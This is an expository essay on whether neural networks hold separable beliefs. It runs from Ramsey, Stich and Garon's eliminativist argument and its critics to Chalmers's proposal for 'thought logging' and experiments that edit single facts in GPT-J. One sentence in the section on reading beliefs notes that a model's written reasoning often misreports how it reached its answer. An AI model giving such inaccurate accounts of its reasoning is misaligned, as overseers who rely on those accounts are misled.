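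### An argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use a larger example to argue that this difference might mean that beliefs don't exist. Their network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with a total of 73 weights and biases. They trained it on 16 statements about dogs, cats and fish until its output was above 0.9 for the ten true statements and below 0.1 for the six false ones. The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, and "Dogs have paws" switches on six of those eight, so the network uses many of the same weights for both.

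They then trained network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth statement. The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new fact alone.

It is also unclear how many facts network A holds. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither statement was in its training data. The three-line program has answers only for statements on its list.

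Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Inspector Clouseau to explain what common sense assumes about beliefs. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have drawn this conclusion from what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both. Most people would assume that one of these explanations is correct.

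The argument then goes as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states. A man can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else, and Clouseau's belief about the hotel can lead him to a conclusion while his belief about the train plays no part.
2. Network A has no separate part for each statement. Many of the same weights and hidden units contribute to every answer.
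3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one particular stored statement helped to cause an answer.
4. If human memory is a network of this kind, nothing in it matches the common-sense idea of a belief.
5. When a better theory contains nothing that matches some entity in the old theory, it can be reasonable to conclude that the entity does not exist. Scientists concluded this about caloric, the fluid that was once supposed to explain heat. On this reasoning, beliefs would not exist either.

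Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional claim and take no position on whether human memory works this way. They also accept that the last step, from a theory being badly wrong to the things it describes not existing, is a matter of judgement. For example, Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that the planets did not exist.

### Two replies about dispositions and distributed facts

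Some critics suggested that a network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activations it produces when given the statement "Dogs have fur". In network A, that pattern is the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 across the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people hold many beliefs for years without using them. A network produces a pattern only while it processes an input, and only one pattern at a time, so on this proposal an idle network would have no beliefs.

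Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a second version, in which the belief is the network's disposition to produce that pattern. A network can have this disposition while idle, just as a dry sugar lump is soluble. Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last, but object that they are not separate, because they all depend on the same weights. If Clouseau's memory worked like network A, his disposition to respond to "The hotel is closed" could not contribute to a conclusion while his disposition about the train stayed inactive.

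Egan (1995) argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that step 3 does not follow from step 2. Something spread across a network can still have effects of its own, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that it can't. She cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which someone can add or delete a single representation, even though it is spread across the network.

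The four-weight network can be used to test both replies. Its weights are the sum of three lists, one for each fact:

| Fact | Its share of the four weights | Contribution when asked about fish and fins |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Fish have fins | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Cats do not have gills | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

When someone asks about fish and fins, the fact about dogs contributes nothing. The question that is senseless according to step 3 therefore has a clear answer here. The network can also lose its disposition to accept "Dogs have fur" without losing the others. Both replies succeed for this network, even though all three dispositions depend on the same four weights.

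The facts in the small network are separate only because their codes are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and four weights have room for at most four such codes. Network A passes 16 overlapping statements through four hidden units that do not simply add up their inputs, so its weights may not divide into one share for each fact.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be seriously undermined if such networks stored statements separately in some hidden way. They left it to critics to show that this was likely. The evidence from larger networks is still incomplete. According to *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, there is good evidence that networks represent some features as directions in activation space, but the claim that they represent everything this way is much more speculative.

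Philosophers also dispute step 1. In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, van Gelder contrasts the view that beliefs are discrete internal states with Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett's view that they are some function of behaviour. On their view, a person could have beliefs without a separate brain state for each one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend the internal view against Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that learning means acquiring dispositions rather than mental structures.

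Deciding whether a network has a capability doesn't require settling this dispute. Network A can judge whether dogs have fur, even if that doesn't amount to a belief. But how a network stores its facts affects whether anyone can find, count or remove them one at a time.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

The contrast between programs and networks is less sharp than the list of three facts suggests, because programs can also do things that none of their lines state. Dennett distinguishes three ways in which a system can represent something:

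- It represents a fact explicitly if it contains an item with that meaning, in a form that some part of the system can read and use. The line "Dogs have fur" is an example.
- It represents a fact implicitly if its explicit statements logically imply that fact. A program with the lines "All mammals have fur" and "Dogs are mammals" implicitly represents that dogs have fur.
- It represents something tacitly if it is built so that it behaves appropriately, without containing any statement of what it is doing or statements that imply it.

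Deleting a line from a symbolic program does not always remove what the program can do. A program that contains "Dogs are mammals", "Mammals have fur" and "Dogs have fur" can lose the third line and still answer that dogs have fur, as long as it can infer this from the other two. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger tested unlearning only on facts that do not imply one another.

A symbolic program can behave as if it followed a rule that its code doesn't contain. Dennett's best-known example is a chess program that the designer of a rival program criticized because it "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents could use this description to predict its moves, but the habit came from the combined effect of instructions about other things.

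Rule-based theories of the human mind have a similar gap. Egan points out that people have too many standing beliefs to store each one as a separate entry in memory. Defenders of these theories therefore treat many beliefs as dispositions to produce an entry when needed. Egan adds that these defenders have not explained how such a belief comes to play a role in thinking.

Even an explicit rule depends on a tacit ability to use it. Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something cannot always consist in consulting instructions, because following an instruction is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well required a further instruction, that instruction would need another, and so on without end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes from this argument that acting on an inner representation ultimately requires "an ability simply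 to do things". Likewise, the line "All mammals have fur" does nothing in a computer unless the machine can apply it, and at some point the machine must simply be built to carry out instructions.

The weights of an idle network mostly represent facts tacitly. The file explicitly contains numbers, which a loading program can read, but it does not contain the statement that dogs have fur or other statements that imply it. The network is set up so that it will answer correctly when someone runs it. A running language model can also represent the fact explicitly, by writing "Dogs have fur" and then reading the sentence as part of its input. An idle model cannot do this, whereas a rule-based program keeps its explicit statements when it is off.

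Ryle thought of knowing how as a disposition that a person can exercise in many ways. Someone who knows French may show it by translating a letter, laughing at a joke or noticing a mistake, and still knows French while asleep. This fits the claim that an idle network keeps its abilities, but gives less support to the idea that the weights contain knowledge which the network looks up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that explaining know-how through mental representations brings back the difficulties Ryle introduced the concept to avoid.

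### Which skills carry over to new inputs?

Suppose one system adds two-digit numbers by looking up each pair in a table of 8,100 answers, while another adds the digits column by column and carries. Both give the same answer to every two-digit sum. But the column method works for numbers of any length, while the table has no entry for 123 + 34. They also fail differently. Losing the table's entry for 23 + 34 would leave the other 8,099 intact, whereas a fault in the carrying step would make thousands of sums wrong.

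Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a similar distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific computation. A computation is content-specific if it gives appropriate results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. An image classifier, for example, turns pictures of trains into the label "train". This is little guide to how it should classify cherries, so it must learn each response separately. A computation is non-content-specific if it works the same way whatever its inputs represent. From "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", one can conclude that Abe flies, and the same step works for any other animal and activity.

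Shea argues that training gives a basic network a large collection of content-specific dispositions, which helps explain catastrophic forgetting. He notes that such a network isn't literally a look-up table, since its later layers can reuse the results of earlier ones. He applies the distinction only to whole patterns of activation. Each unit multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the input means.

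Content-specific computation requires many separate dispositions when the right response depends on a long history, a point Shea takes from Charles Gallistel and Adam King. If an animal makes one of ten possible observations each day and its best action depends on the last five days, there are 100,000 (10⁵) possible histories. A system that needed a separate disposition for each history would need ten times as many for every extra day.

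An alternative is to give the network a separate memory. In one design Shea describes, the system records each situation it meets and the reward that followed. When it meets a new situation, it calculates how similar each stored situation is to the new one and averages the rewards from the closest matches. The calculation is the same whatever the situations contain, and the system can store a new one without changing what it has already learned. But each decision takes longer as the memory grows.

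A content-specific skill can be expected to work only on inputs like those in training, while a general procedure should also work on unfamiliar ones. As with the two ways of adding, a test that uses only familiar inputs cannot distinguish the skill from the procedure. Evaluators therefore need inputs on which the associations learned in training give wrong answers or no answer. Shea cites a network with a separate memory that passed such a test. It learned to identify which item played a given role in a story, even when the answer went against the correlations in its training data.

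Ordinary networks can store general procedures too. The language models in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* learned to continue a repeated random sequence. Because the sequence is random, associations between particular words do not help, so the models must have learned to copy whatever followed the same item earlier. Shea treats GPT-3, an early large language model, as an example of the content-specific way of handling long inputs. This result counts against that treatment, because at least some of what transformers do with their prompts is more general.

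### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read a network's attitudes from its internal workings. An attitude here is a relation to a whole statement, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.5. He thinks identifying individual concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if researchers know the whole statement, the network could hold it as a goal or only as a prediction.

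Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive. For example, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, he says, activations would encode the active attitudes and weights would encode the dispositional ones. An idle network could therefore have dispositional attitudes but no active ones.

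Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that dogs have fur arguably also believes that "dogs have fur or the moon is made of cheese", and there are endless statements like this. Chalmers suggests that a log could be limited to active attitudes, but that log would be blank for an idle network, whatever the network had stored.

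Existing methods provide only parts of such a log:

- Probes can read some statements. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network's moves changed to suit. But each statement needs its own probe.
- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a short list of active features, can find concepts that nobody was looking for. One of them had 34 million possible features for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 100 active at a time. Most of these features are closer to single concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than to statements.
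- A model's written reasoning already consists of statements, but it often misreports how the model reached its answer and leaves much out.

Chalmers answers the objection that networks have no minds and so cannot have beliefs by saying that researchers can use a broader notion that does not require a mind, as when we say a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. He also thinks a network could have attitudes without being built around them, which Ramsey and colleagues deny for networks like theirs. The disagreement matters in practice because a log with a separate entry for each belief would be misleading if the network used all its stored facts together.

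### Editing a single fact

Experiments in which researchers try to change one fact bear on this disagreement. Chalmers describes a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of how the language model GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They looked for it in three steps:

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris".
2. They disturbed the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave this answer.
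3. They restored the original activations in one place at a time, to see where this brought "Paris" back.

Restoring the activations just before the output worked best, as expected. Restoring those in a middle layer worked second best, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact there. The researchers then changed that layer's weights so that the model output "Rome". The change also affected other responses. For example, the model's advice on how to see the Eiffel Tower now included flying to Rome.

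This is evidence that a network's facts are not always too entangled to change individually. But Chalmers also reports that such edits are fragile. After the edit, the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given the words "Rome has a tower called". The results also seem to depend on particular words, since the model handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. The edit therefore seems to have changed how the model responds to certain prompts about the tower, rather than changing a single record that it uses whenever the location matters. A rule-based program could answer in both directions from one line if it could search by either the tower or the city.

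An edit can also affect facts that nobody meant to change. Suppose that "Dogs have fleas" has the code +1, +1, +1, −1 in the four-weight network. The total is 2, so the network accepts the statement, although nobody trained it to. The smallest change to the weights that removes this answer subtracts 0.5 from the first three and adds 0.5 to the fourth. The totals for the original three statements then change from 4, 4 and −4 to 3, 3 and −5. All three answers are still correct, but two are closer to failing. If a network stores many overlapping facts, a long series of edits could cause errors, much as small shifts gradually wore away old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

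Editing a program can have side effects too. If someone deletes "Dogs are mammals" to stop a program from concluding that dogs have fur, the program may also stop concluding that dogs are warm-blooded. In a small program, a programmer can find the affected conclusions by following the rules that use the deleted line. Researchers who edit a large network usually have to find side effects by testing the edited model, and they may miss those they do not think to test for.
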